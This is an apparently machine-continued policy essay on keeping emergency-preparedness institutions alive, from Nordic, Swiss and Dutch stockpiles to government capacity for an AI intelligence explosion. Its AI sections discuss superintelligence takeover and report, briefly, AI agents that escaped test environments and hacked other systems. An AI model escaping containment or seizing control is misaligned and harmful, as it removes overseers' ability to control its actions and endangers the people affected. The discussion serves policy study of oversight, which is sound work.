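Daily work can crowd out the emergency role. A flu vaccine factory can't switch to a pandemic vaccine mid-season without giving up seasonal doses, which also save lives. Contracts should therefore settle in advance who decides whether to switch and who pays for the lost production. Clear terms might also reassure companies like those that avoided the American centres.

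Ordinary demand may also differ from what a crisis requires. About 84% of the world's pandemic flu vaccine capacity depends on chicken eggs. An avian flu that spread to people could also kill the hens, so factories might lose their egg supply in the kind of pandemic experts have long feared. Egg-based capacity would also have been of little use against COVID-19.

Finally, efficiency drives tend to remove the spare capacity that an emergency requires. The world bought about 760 million doses of seasonal flu vaccine in 2022, roughly half of what its factories could make. A company looking for savings has good reason to close some of the unused half, and outsiders might not notice. *What we know and don't know about global vaccine manufacturing capacity*, a Center for Global Development paper, reports that existing surveys give little information about how far production could expand in a crisis.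 Governments can pay companies to keep spare capacity, as the EU does, but that creates another preparedness budget that somebody has to defend in quiet years.

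## Institutions that stayed ready through long quiet periods

Finland, Switzerland and the Netherlands have paid for preparedness for decades, including long periods without a serious test. Sweden had a system much like Finland's but dismantled most of it after the Cold War. Comparing the four gives some idea of what makes preparedness last, though the other three have also let important parts of their systems deteriorate.

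### Finland's fund outside the budget

Finland entered the Second World War badly supplied, although official committees had been studying wartime shortages since 1924. It set up a National Board of Economic Defence in 1955 and passed a stockpiling law in 1958. According to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Historic view*, the state budget contained no money for stockpiling after 1963. In 1970 parliament complained of serious deficiencies, and the government provided 2 million marks for oil.

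A visible threat was evidently not enough to keep Finland's stockpiling funded. The country had fought the Soviet Union twice within living memory and shared a long border with it, yet for about seven years its budget included no money for stockpiling.

In 1972, a year before the first oil crisis, Finland introduced a levy on liquid fuels to pay for the stocks. In 1986 it put the money into a fund outside the state budget. The National Emergency Supply Agency (NESA) recounts in its *1990s* that a working group set up in 1991 found budget funding too inflexible and proposed merging the fund with the planning office. The merger created NESA, which opened in January 1993 under a new security of supply law.

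The agency had only 103 employees in 2024, but its network included about 1,500 companies and other organisations, according to a National Emergency Supply Agency (2025) presentation. Companies in the same industry meet in "pools", such as those for electricity, ports and food manufacturing, to plan how they would keep working in a crisis. Laws passed in 1983 and 1984 introduced compulsory stocks of imported fuels and medicines. The council that monitors the system includes senior officials, but also a trade union leader and the heads of a telecoms company, a dairy company and the main industry confederation, which gives the agency defenders outside government.

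The levy kept the system going, but its real value fell. The National Audit Office of Finland's *Funding base for security of supply* (2025) found that its annual yield had almost halved after inflation since the early 2000s. In 2025 the levy raised €36.4 million, less than the €40.0 million that stockpiling cost, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Annual Review and Sustainability Report 2025*. Most of the money came from fossil fuels. If fuel sales fall by 2% a year and inflation is 2%, the real yield of a levy fixed per litre halves in about 17 years without anyone voting for a cut.

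Other authorities also relied on the fund. Some had not budgeted for critical work, so the agency paid for it, including the salaries of officials at the national cyber security centre. The American prevention fund had a similar problem, in that protected money replaced ordinary funding.

Parliament eventually fixed the levy with a law that took effect on 1 April 2026. The fee is now higher and is charged mainly on electricity use, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *New law supports the strengthening and financial base of security of supply* (2026). The agency expects it to raise about €66 million in 2026 and €92 million in 2027, on top of a fund worth about €2 billion, most of it in stored goods. But Parliament acted only after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the law is weak evidence that Finland would have acted in a quiet year. The law also moved the agency's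 running costs, about €25 million a year, to the national budget. Salaries therefore no longer come out of the fund, but they are now subject to yearly budget politics.

When the COVID-19 pandemic began in 2020, Finland had masks in store while many countries had almost none, but many of the masks were a decade old and some were in poor condition, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. The agency then ordered Chinese masks, a purchase it would not normally have handled itself, through intermediaries with little experience of the trade. One delivery proved unfit for hospitals, and the agency's head resigned in April. The staff had looked after a stockpile but had little practice at buying when countries worldwide were competing for supplies. Five years later, the auditors still found weak controls. Since 2020 the chief executive alone had decided nearly all of the agency's internal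 guidelines, including those on managing risk.

### Swiss stocks that belong to importers

Switzerland's lack of preparation caused chaos in the First World War (Swissinfo, 2019). In the early 1930s the government made private mills hold stocks (SwissCommunity, *Switzerland's emergency stocks*). A law that came into force in summer 1938 let it demand stocks of essential goods in general (Swiss National Museum, *Food rationing in Switzerland*, 2022). The country therefore took some 15 to 20 years to act on much of the lesson, but did so before the next war.

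The current system rests on the *National Economic Supply Act* (2016). It works as follows:

1. The government decides which goods are essential and how much to store, usually in months of average demand. The target is four months for rice and four and a half for petrol and diesel.
2. Any company that imports more than a set amount must sign a contract with the Federal Office for National Economic Supply. The contract fixes the quantity, the place of storage and how the company will replace the goods.
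3. The company buys the goods and owns them. It can borrow the money cheaply, because the government guarantees the loan, and it gets a tax break.
4. Importers, and in some industries domestic producers, pay a contribution on each sale or import into their industry's guarantee fund. The fund then pays the companies for storage and covers losses when prices fall. Consumers bear the cost through slightly higher prices.
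5. The company sells the stored goods through its normal business and replaces them with fresh ones.

Between 260 and 280 Swiss companies held stocks at the end of 2025, depending on the official count. Inspectors made 832 checks that year and found 19 violations, according to the Federal Office for National Economic Supply's supervision report, *Berichterstattung über die Aufsichtstätigkeit und die Garantiefonds der Pflichtlagerorganisationen* (2026). Swiss officials therefore know fairly well what is stored, whereas the American health department does not know whether its grants have made states ready.

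#### When rotation works

Rotation keeps stocks fresh at little cost, but only for goods that people use in large amounts anyway. If a company always sells its oldest goods first, the age of those goods when it sells them is

S / U

where S is the size of the stock and U is ordinary use per year. Rotation prevents waste if this age is below the shelf life. A four-month stock of rice is never more than about four months old. A stock of masks equal to ten years of ordinary use would be ten years old by the time anyone used the last of it. If masks keep for five years, half the stock would expire first.

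Swiss officials ended compulsory stocks of grass and clover seed in the 1990s, partly because farmers used the stored seed too slowly and losses were considerable, according to the Federal Office for National Economic Supply's *Report on Strategic Stockpiling 2023* (2023). Finland seems to have had the same problem with its old masks. For goods that are used too slowly, a government has to accept some waste, store less, or pay a manufacturer to be ready to make more.

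#### A smaller system

The Swiss system survived partly by shrinking. The cost of compulsory stocks fell 62% before adjusting for inflation, from 307 million francs in 1995 (43 per resident) to 116 million in 2022 (13 per resident). The fall resembles the decline in American preparedness grants, but low interest rates and lower demand for oil account for some of it. Stock targets are set in months of demand, so they fall automatically when people use less. The government also deliberately cut food and energy stocks and shortened the list of goods. By 2025 the cost had risen again to 137 million francs, or about 15 per resident.

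The stocks are used often. Between 2019 and 2022, companies drew on stored medicines 416 times to fill gaps in supply, and the federal office reports that hospitals always had the medication they needed. In 2022, the government released about 450,000 cubic metres of fuel when low water on the Rhine, rail problems and French strikes held up imports. Dealing with these frequent small shortages probably helps to keep the system working well and companies aware of its purpose.

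Switzerland also gave up its ethanol stock when it opened its alcohol market to competition in 2019, and it had no adequate reserve when demand for hand disinfectant soared in March 2020. That autumn the government ordered a new reserve of more than 6,000 tonnes.

Switzerland's jet fuel stocks were below target when the Iran war began in February 2026. They were 26% below target at the end of 2025, and in April they would have lasted 72 days instead of the required 90, according to Bluewin's *Switzerland has less petroleum in storage than it should have* (2026). The federal office had called such gaps normal, because companies take time to adjust to changes in demand. Stocks of petrol, diesel and heating oil were all above target.

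The office in charge has deteriorated more than the stocks. A levy can keep fuel in the tanks even when the organisation that should decide when to use it lacks direction. *Digitale Transformation* (Eidgenössische Finanzkontrolle, 2025), a Swiss federal audit, found that the office had had no current strategy since 2018 and had high staff turnover from 2022 to 2024. The office had never used its power to seize goods or withdraw permits, and had only once used its power to give other federal agencies supply tasks.

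### Dutch dikes and the water boards

Dutch water boards date from the thirteenth century and long predate the Dutch state. These largely elected local governments maintain dikes, manage water levels and treat sewage, and they collect their own taxes. They budgeted for €4.61 billion in levies in 2026, up from €3.95 billion in 2024 (CBS, *Revenues water board levies; budget and actual*). In 2023 they needed about €1.9 billion for flood defences and €1.6 billion for wastewater (Agraaf, *Waterschappen heffen in 2023 zo'n 3,5 miljard euro, hoogste bedrag sinds 2009*, 2023). Combining the two jobs may help protect the dikes, because residents would soon notice if a board stopped treating sewage but might not notice a neglected dike for years.

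The national government took on a larger role after the North Sea flood of 1953, which killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. Since 2012 the Delta Act has provided for a Delta Fund and a Delta Commissioner, who oversees long-term planning. The plans cover six years in detail and the next six in outline, with a look ahead to 2050. The ministry and the water boards each pay half the cost of strengthening dikes under the main programme, according to the Delta Programme's *Delta Plan for Flood Risk Management*.

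The country also aims to ensure that by 2050 nobody living behind a dike faces more than a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood, according to the Delta Programme's *Delta Decision for Flood Risk Management*. In a town of 100,000 people, that allows an average of one death a year, although in practice there would be none for a very long time and then perhaps many at once. Engineers can estimate whether a dike meets the standard without waiting for a flood. This partly solves the problem of getting credit for preventing disasters, because a minister can point to a dike that failed the standard last year and meets it now.

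The Delta Fund has weaker protection than the water boards' money. According to the Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management's *Jaarverslag van het Deltafonds (J)* (2026), it comes mostly from the ministry's budget, not from a levy. The fund spent €1.94 billion in 2025, and water boards finished 11 dike projects and started eight. Spending exceeded the final plan by about €160 million because the ministry, expecting delays, had scheduled more work than it had cash for, and there were fewer delays than it expected. This is a better problem than the slow spending that made America's BRIC grants easy to attack.

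But the ministry then had to bring forward about €225 million from 2027 to cover 2026. One cause, according to Rijksfinanciën, was that the fund had not received its usual compensation for rising prices. The Delta Programme expects to need €38 billion until 2050 but to have only €29 billion. In September 2026 the commissioner, Co Verdaas, called for water spending of all kinds to rise from about 1% of GDP to at least 2%, DutchNews.nl (2026) reported. Having an official whose job is to make such calls keeps water spending under discussion, but it does not oblige the government to pay.

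High rivers tested the defences in 1995, when authorities evacuated about 250,000 people and the dikes held. In July 2021, floods killed more than 200 people in Germany and Belgium but nobody in the Netherlands, although the province of Limburg suffered heavy damage. Preparation probably helped, but the death tolls are a poor measure of how much it helped, because the worst flooding in Germany and Belgium was in steep valleys, where water rises much faster.

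### Sweden's dismantled system

During the Cold War, Sweden stored food, fuel, medicines and raw materials, gave many private companies wartime duties, and built shelters for about 7 million people. Parliament set defence policy for several years at a time, usually with broad support.

The case for these preparations weakened when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Sweden ran down its food stocks during the 1990s, especially after it joined the European Union in 1995 and could expect to rely on the common market. In 2002 it closed the agency in charge of civil preparedness, handed some of its work to a new crisis agency, and stopped building public shelters. When the state pharmacy monopoly ended in 2009, Sweden also lost its emergency arrangements for storing medicines, which had been the state company's responsibility.

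Sweden made these cuts partly because an invasion had become much less likely, and a country that never closes anything will keep paying to prepare for old dangers. Its mistake was to give up capacity that would also have been useful in other emergencies and would take many years to rebuild. In spring 2020, Swedish hospitals and care homes were short of protective equipment.

Sweden's government restarted civil defence planning in 2015, after Russia had annexed Crimea. In 2020 the country began its first joint national exercise of military and civil defence in more than 30 years. A 2024 defence bill set out over 35 billion kronor of additional civil defence spending for 2025–2030, or roughly 550 kronor (about €50) per resident each year. Finland's emergency stockpiling cost €4.53 per resident in 2025, excluding capital costs. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Swedish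 money also pays for rescue services and health care, among other things, and because Sweden saved money during the years without civil defence planning.

### What the survivors had that Sweden lacked

| | Finland | Switzerland | Netherlands | Sweden, before dismantling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | Soviet Union, then Russia | Loss of imports, remembered from two wars | Sea and rivers | Soviet Union, until 1991 |
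| Dedicated levy | Since 1972 | Yes | Yes for water boards, mostly no for the Delta Fund | Mostly ordinary budget money |
| Private companies | Some must hold stocks; many join pools | Own the stocks and receive payment for storage | Pay the levy and do building work | Many had wartime duties |
| Exercises or checks | Exercises since 1960 | Hundreds of inspections a year | Dikes judged against a legal standard | Large exercises |
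| Cross-party agreement | Broad | Broad | Broad | Broad, including for much of the dismantling |

Sweden dismantled its system despite having exercises, preparedness duties for private companies, and political agreement, so none of these is enough to save a system. Agreement may even have made the dismantling easier, since few politicians were left to object. The clearest differences from the systems that lasted are that Sweden mostly lacked a dedicated levy and that its main threat seemed to disappear.

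The four cases cannot separate these two explanations, because the countries with levies also stayed aware of the threats they faced. Comparisons within countries are more useful. Finland had a threatening neighbour in the 1960s but no levy, and its stockpiling money ran out. In the Netherlands, the same sea threatens both sets of defences, but the water boards can raise their own taxes when prices rise, while the Delta Fund went without its usual compensation. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the fund's spending on flood safety roughly doubled between 2021 and 2025. Levies also do not protect every stock. Switzerland's were well established, but it still dropped its seed and ethanol stocks when they became awkward or seemed unnecessary.

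Even a perfect match between a feature and survival would prove little with so few cases. Suppose that half of all preparedness systems have a certain feature and that it has no effect on whether they last. The chance that three survivors all have it and the one failure lacks it is (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. But the table compares five features, and if they are independent, the chance that at least one matches survival perfectly by luck is about 28%.

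The three surviving systems were also chosen for comparison because they survived. A fairer test would start with every country that set up a levy or a compulsory stock in, say, 1960, and count how many still have one. Mexico's disaster fund lasted only about 24 years despite having a guaranteed share of the budget, and a search for failures would surely find more. Preparedness is also easier to sustain in Finland and the Netherlands because Russia and the sea are hard to forget. All three survivors are in rich, well-governed countries, where any system is easier to maintain.

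### Oil stocks in countries without an obvious threat

Emergency oil stocks help test whether geography explains preparedness, because countries in very different positions hold them. The International Energy Agency, founded in 1974 after the first oil crisis, requires members that are net oil importers to hold reserves equal to 90 days of net imports. The rule has outlasted the Cold War and several long periods of cheap oil. Sweden felt safe enough to run down its food stocks, but it kept the oil stocks it had an international obligation to maintain, and it left oil companies with the legal duty to hold them.

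In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, members jointly released oil from their stocks to calm the market, and Switzerland contributed 57,000 cubic metres of heating oil. This kind of agreement makes it harder for one government to quietly save money by running down its stocks, because the other members have a reason to object.

Oil is an unusually easy case, however. Motorists buy it every day, so companies can rotate the stock without waste, and price shocks come often enough to remind voters and ministers why the stock exists. Governments would have more trouble applying the rule to protective suits or antidotes, which have few ordinary buyers and which a country may not need for decades.

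## What preparing for an intelligence explosion requires

People still disagree about what a government should keep ready for an intelligence explosion, whereas governments know what an oil reserve is for. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, one of the fullest attempts to answer this question, the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into about a decade, and that many hard decisions would then arrive close together. They say some preparations would work only if made beforehand.

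### A century of progress in a decade

The argument starts from growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The computing power available to run AI models grows about 2.5-fold each year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year. If both trends continue, the number of AI systems of that ability that companies can run grows 25-fold a year. That is 2,400% growth, or 600 times the human rate. The difference matters little while AI does a small part of the world's research, but once AI contributes as much as people do, total research effort grows at close to AI's rate.

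Research progress grows more slowly than research effort, because the easiest discoveries tend to come first and researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of progress in ten years would take about a 600-fold increase in research effort, or slightly less than a doubling every year.

Their conservative case assumes that training runs have stopped growing by the time AI matches human researchers, and that AI doesn't set off a loop in which better AI speeds up its own improvement. They put the odds of such a loop at roughly even. Under these assumptions, software still becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year and computing power for running models doubles annually, so research effort grows fivefold a year, or about 10 million-fold in a decade. Because slow experiments and scarce equipment would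 hold research back, they raise the required growth in effort to 10,000-fold. Growth in the conservative case still exceeds that by a factor of about 1,000.

That margin protects the argument against sizeable errors in the growth rates, but it helps less if thinking can't replace experiments. If a drug trial takes three years, adding a million AI researchers won't shorten it to three months. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that average progress could still reach a century's worth through mathematics, computer science and simulation, even if medicine made no progress, and that better thinking would also help researchers choose better experiments.

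Which fields speed up matters more to a government than the average rate of progress. If mathematics advanced by several centuries in a decade and medicine by only ten years, the decade might count as a century of progress, but it would bring fewer emergencies than that label suggests. Cyberattacks, surveillance and persuasion depend mostly on software, though, and those alone could take up much of a government's attention.

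MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind decisions such as how to control new weapons, how to stop a small group from using AI to seize a country, and what rights to give digital beings if some of them can suffer. Technology would speed up, but elections, treaties and human thought mostly would not. They imagine the twentieth century happening ten times faster, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part, wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their decision would have been quite different and much riskier. At the same pace, a treaty that took three years to negotiate would span 30 years' worth of technical change.

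### What can be left until later

A sceptic can accept all of this and still see no reason to prepare for most of it. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might have harmful aims and take over, which would make plans for handling digital rights or new weapons useless. If it instead did what people want, it could solve those problems better than anyone can today. On this view, only alignment, the work of making AI pursue the aims people intend, is urgent.

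MacAskill and Moorhouse agree in some cases. Searching by hand for new drugs is less worthwhile if AI will soon do it much faster, and they would leave most work on nanotechnology until later. But they give several reasons why other work can't wait:

- Some dangers come before the help does. A leader could use moderately advanced AI to seize power, and would then control the more advanced systems that might have undone it.
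- Laws, treaties and training take years, and superintelligence wouldn't necessarily make them much quicker. Many of the people in charge during an intelligence explosion will have taken office before it began.
- Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each agree now to share power with the other, but a winner would have no reason to agree afterwards.
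- Officials may be unable to use good AI advice when it arrives. Secrecy and procurement rules already keep civil servants in sensitive jobs from easily using the best models.

The bargain between rivals depends on how they value power. A country that cares only about its average share would be indifferent between a certain 20% of the world's resources and a 20% chance of all of them. If value instead rises with the square root of the share, the certain 20% is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, and the gamble is worth only 0.2. The agreement would be hard to enforce, since the winner could break it just when nobody could stop it. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves call credible commitments very challenging, and this is the weakest of their reasons.

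The best remaining objection is that people may prepare for the wrong things. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that somebody trying hard in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the next century's main challenges. A detailed plan for one threat can also leave a country unready for another, as happened with Britain's influenza plan. This is a strong reason not to write elaborate rules now for, say, the ownership of distant star systems, but a much weaker reason not to train officials or secure the right to inspect AI companies, because those steps would help with problems that nobody has thought of yet.

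### What would have to be ready

The preparations still worth making despite this objection are slow to arrange and useful in many different emergencies. Governments would need technical staff who can judge whether a test result is alarming or just odd. If governments waited for a crisis to hire them, they would have to compete with AI companies for the same people when the need was most urgent.

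Those staff would need information from inside the companies. Testing a finished model shows what it can do, but the first signs of an intelligence explosion would probably appear in how companies do research, including how much of it AI carries out and whether progress per researcher or per chip is rising.

Someone must also have the job of acting on that information. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger, such as AI having automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. Without one, each in a series of modest advances might seem too small to require a decision. The trigger needs a careful definition, though, because AI can write most of a company's code while people still make most of the choices.

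Carrying out the decision then requires legal authority, for instance to demand records or delay a dangerous training run. It also requires foreign contacts, so that a rival government doesn't have to guess whether a sudden shutdown is a safety measure or preparation for attack.

### How this differs from preparing for a pandemic

Pandemic planners can point to 1918 and COVID-19, but an intelligence explosion has no precedent. Smaller AI incidents may partly fill that gap. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the country's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined (transcript published by the MP Liam Byrne as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Such incidents keep attention on AI, but they may direct it to the wrong risks. After a suspected AI-assisted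 attack on the work and pensions ministry, Burnham ordered reviews of government cyber defences. These reviews are sensible, but they would do little about a company whose AI had begun to improve itself.

The date of a future pandemic or intelligence explosion is unknown, but only pandemics have a past record from which to estimate the odds. An intelligence explosion might give more warning than a new virus because automating research leaves records inside companies, though outsiders would benefit only if they could see those records.

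Knowledge about AI also goes out of date much faster. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, found that recent open models, which anyone can download, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A government that learns of a dangerous ability in a closed model may have only about half a year before that ability is freely available.

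If the value of what testers know halves every six months, readiness in the earlier model decays at a yearly rate of 0.75 instead of 0.2, and the same spending supports little more than a quarter as much of it. A government that starts late has also missed less, since most of its early findings would be out of date anyway. The ability to produce new findings lasts longer, and it depends on skilled people and working relationships with companies.

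Private companies employ most of those people. Vaccine makers are private too, but governments and universities employ many epidemiologists. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that staff at the British institute, apart from senior leaders, can earn at most £145,000 a year, and that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there. Some describe the job as a "tour of duty". Short tours bring in current knowledge, but they also cause staff turnover, which was the main source of harm in Mississippi's ambulance companies.

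Finally, governments had a chance to do better after Ebola and COVID-19, but they may not get one after an intelligence explosion. They would therefore have to learn from exercises what they usually learn from disasters. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some mistakes to be very hard to reverse, especially those that decide who holds power, though they don't think every mistake would be permanent.

### How near informed people think it is

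Two founders of Google DeepMind expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level abilities across most intellectual work, within a few years. Shane Legg provisionally puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Demis Hassabis, who defines AGI as having the full range of human cognitive abilities, expects it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). Both know the technology very well, but they work for a company that benefits when investors and recruits think AGI is close.

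In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse were more cautious about dates. They thought AI would probably match human research effort within two decades, and possibly well within one. MacAskill told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he took seriously the idea of human-level AI in three to five years.

These forecasts are about AGI, which could arrive without an intelligence explosion if the feedback loop is weak and experiments are slow. AI that is superhuman only at programming and research might also start an explosion before it meets Hassabis's definition of AGI. Even Legg's estimate leaves a 35% chance that minimal AGI will not exist by the start of 2028.

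Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of whether AI is already speeding up its research. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal measure of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

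Both statements could be true. If research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, steady progress may require more and more help from AI. The situation may also have changed between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely. Outsiders can't settle the matter without the company's records.

The AI Security Institute's view falls between the two. In a letter that Burnham read to the committee, its directors wrote that companies use AI to build their next models, that there is evidence this is speeding up development, and that how far it will go is highly uncertain. They also concluded, with great uncertainty, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. According to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026), the institute sees no reliable proof that current safety methods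 will work on more powerful systems.

### Whether preparation is already eroding

The United States and Britain both have a public body for testing advanced AI, but the American one has far less money. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, which implies that the British institute gets about $80 million (£60 million) a year.

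| | CAISSI (United States) | AI Security Institute (Britain) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main task | Evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities | Tests advanced models and safeguards, and advises government |
| Yearly budget | $10 million | About $80 million |
| Leadership in November 2026 | Acting director | Two directors |
| Publication | Has stopped publishing its research | Publishes some research and keeps much private |

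CAISI shows several signs of decay seen in other preparedness bodies. In April 2026 it got a new director, who lost the job within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped releasing its reports on AI systems. Frequent changes of director make it harder to keep experienced staff, and unpublished reports are little help to other governments or to a later administration.

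The White House remains interested in the subject, however. President Trump has announced a "Super Intelligence Force" and named an AI czar. His administration plans to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official said the move would bring them closer to decisions about AI. It could also bring the centre more money. Critics worry that politics or the industry's wishes will influence the centre's findings. The history of the White House pandemic office suggests that a later president could also drop the work without asking Congress.

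A law would give the centre some protection. In June a House committee approved a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But a similar law didn't stop the pandemic office from losing all its staff.

Britain is the best evidence against a general decline. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, announced what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023, and it has survived under two Labour prime ministers. It has more than 100 technical staff. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing. Burnham publicly credited Sunak with creating it, an unusual case of a politician getting credit for preparedness from an opponent.

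The institute's funding is growing too. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million, about twice the institute's present annual budget. Burnham has also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. But 2026 has been a year of alarming AI news, and the panic-and-neglect pattern predicts a surge of money in such years. It isn't yet clear whether the new funding will last through a quiet year. The institute also has no regulatory power, and companies don't tell its researchers how they train their best models.

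The themes of international AI summits have moved away from safety. The first, at Bletchley Park in 2023, was called the "AI Safety Summit". Seoul added innovation and inclusion in 2024, and the next two were the "AI Action Summit" in Paris in 2025 and the "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi in 2026. A wider agenda isn't necessarily worse, but each host chose the theme, so no permanent body kept safety as the main topic. Burnham now wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to return the focus to safety. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four principles for an international agreement, including human control and independent checks on developers.

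Company promises can also weaken. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, a decision that critics raised in a November statement, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). One can reasonably argue that pausing alone would only hand the lead to less careful rivals, but that was equally true in 2023. Fading attention doesn't explain this change. A promise to pause requires little sacrifice while the danger is distant, and much more once competitors are close behind.

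### New powers and channels

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if officials on both sides know enough to explain what has happened.

An American executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this is a licensing system in practice, because the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for almost three weeks. The government therefore has considerable power over releases, but a small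 and unsettled centre is helping to judge them. In September, Trump also asked companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact, without saying how his administration would check whether they did.

The European Union has clearer legal powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). Reuters reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps as soon as that month, over AI agents that got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

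Those cases may show whether the law covers companies' internal work. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such testing outside the law, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The American framework also applies to models approaching release. An intelligence explosion could begin with models that a company is using only for its own research, months before it plans to sell them. Burnham's suggestion that independent experts might work inside the laboratories would address this more directly, but Britain would currently need the companies' consent.

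## Keeping AI preparation alive over a wait of unknown length

A testing centre or an inspection power can help in an intelligence explosion only if it still exists when the explosion begins. Its chance of lasting until then depends heavily on the length of the wait.

### Which comes first

Suppose that an intelligence explosion arrives at a constant yearly rate h, and that governments close or hollow out a preparedness body at a constant yearly rate c and never rebuild it. The chance that the explosion comes first, while the body still works, is

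h / (h + c)

| Yearly rate of the event (h) | Average wait | Body still working if c = 0.1 | Body still working if c = 0.03 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 3.3 years | 75% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 50% | 77% |
| 0.02 | 50 years | 17% | 40% |

Durability makes a larger proportional difference to a body's chance of surviving the wait when the wait is longer. Cutting the closure rate from 0.1 to 0.03 a year multiplies that chance by 1.2 when the average wait is about three years, and by 2.4 when it is 50. The gain in percentage points is largest for an average wait of around 18 years. It shrinks over much longer waits because even the more durable body will probably have closed.

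A closure rate of 0.1 may be too low for an office that a president can close alone. The White House pandemic offices operated for about 15 years in total between 1998 and 2025, and new administrations closed, merged or emptied them four times. That implies a closure rate (c) of about 0.27 per year. If h is 0.1, the chance of having a working office would then be only 27%.

The model's biggest simplification is to assume that nobody rebuilds a closed body. If governments rebuild it at yearly rate r, the chance becomes (h + r)/(h + r + c). With h = 0.02 and c = 0.1, rebuilding after an average of 20 years (r = 0.05) raises the chance from 17% to 41%, about as much as cutting c to 0.03 would. Good records and a law that keeps an empty office in existence make rebuilding easier, so they can partly substitute for durability. But it usually took an outbreak or attack to revive the pandemic office,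 so for AI, smaller incidents would have to prompt the rebuilding.

The rates aren't constant in practice, either. Closures cluster around changes of government, and h presumably rises as AI improves. The two rates may also be linked, because rapid progress would make the event more likely and the budget easier to defend. In the model, a body is either working or gone, but many decline gradually.

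### Work and money for a lead agency

By the end of 2031, the United States will have had at least one new president and five more yearly budgets. If no intelligence explosion has happened by then, somebody will ask why the country is still paying to prepare for one.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Washington research institute CNAS, proposed that the federal centre for testing advanced AI, now called CAISI, should lead the government's work on AI risks and receive $59.2 million a year. A year later, its annual funding is still $10 million. In June, a House committee approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. An authorisation only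 permits spending, so Congress would still have to approve the money every year. After five years without a crisis, the centre would have few defenders, since it gives no grants to states or hospitals.

A levy on developers would be more reliable. CNAS noted that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft alone expected to invest up to $320 billion in AI in 2025. A charge of 19 cents on every $1,000 of that investment would raise the whole $59.2 million. A percentage would also keep pace with inflation better than Finland's levy per litre did. But it would raise less if AI investment collapsed, when interest in the risks would probably fall too, so the centre would need to save some of the money from good years.

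Money won't keep staff who have nothing to do. CNAS found that the best-paid role in the federal budget for AI evaluation paid $164,000 a year, while OpenAI offered evaluators $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares. A government that can't match those salaries has to offer interesting work, and waiting for an emergency doesn't provide it.

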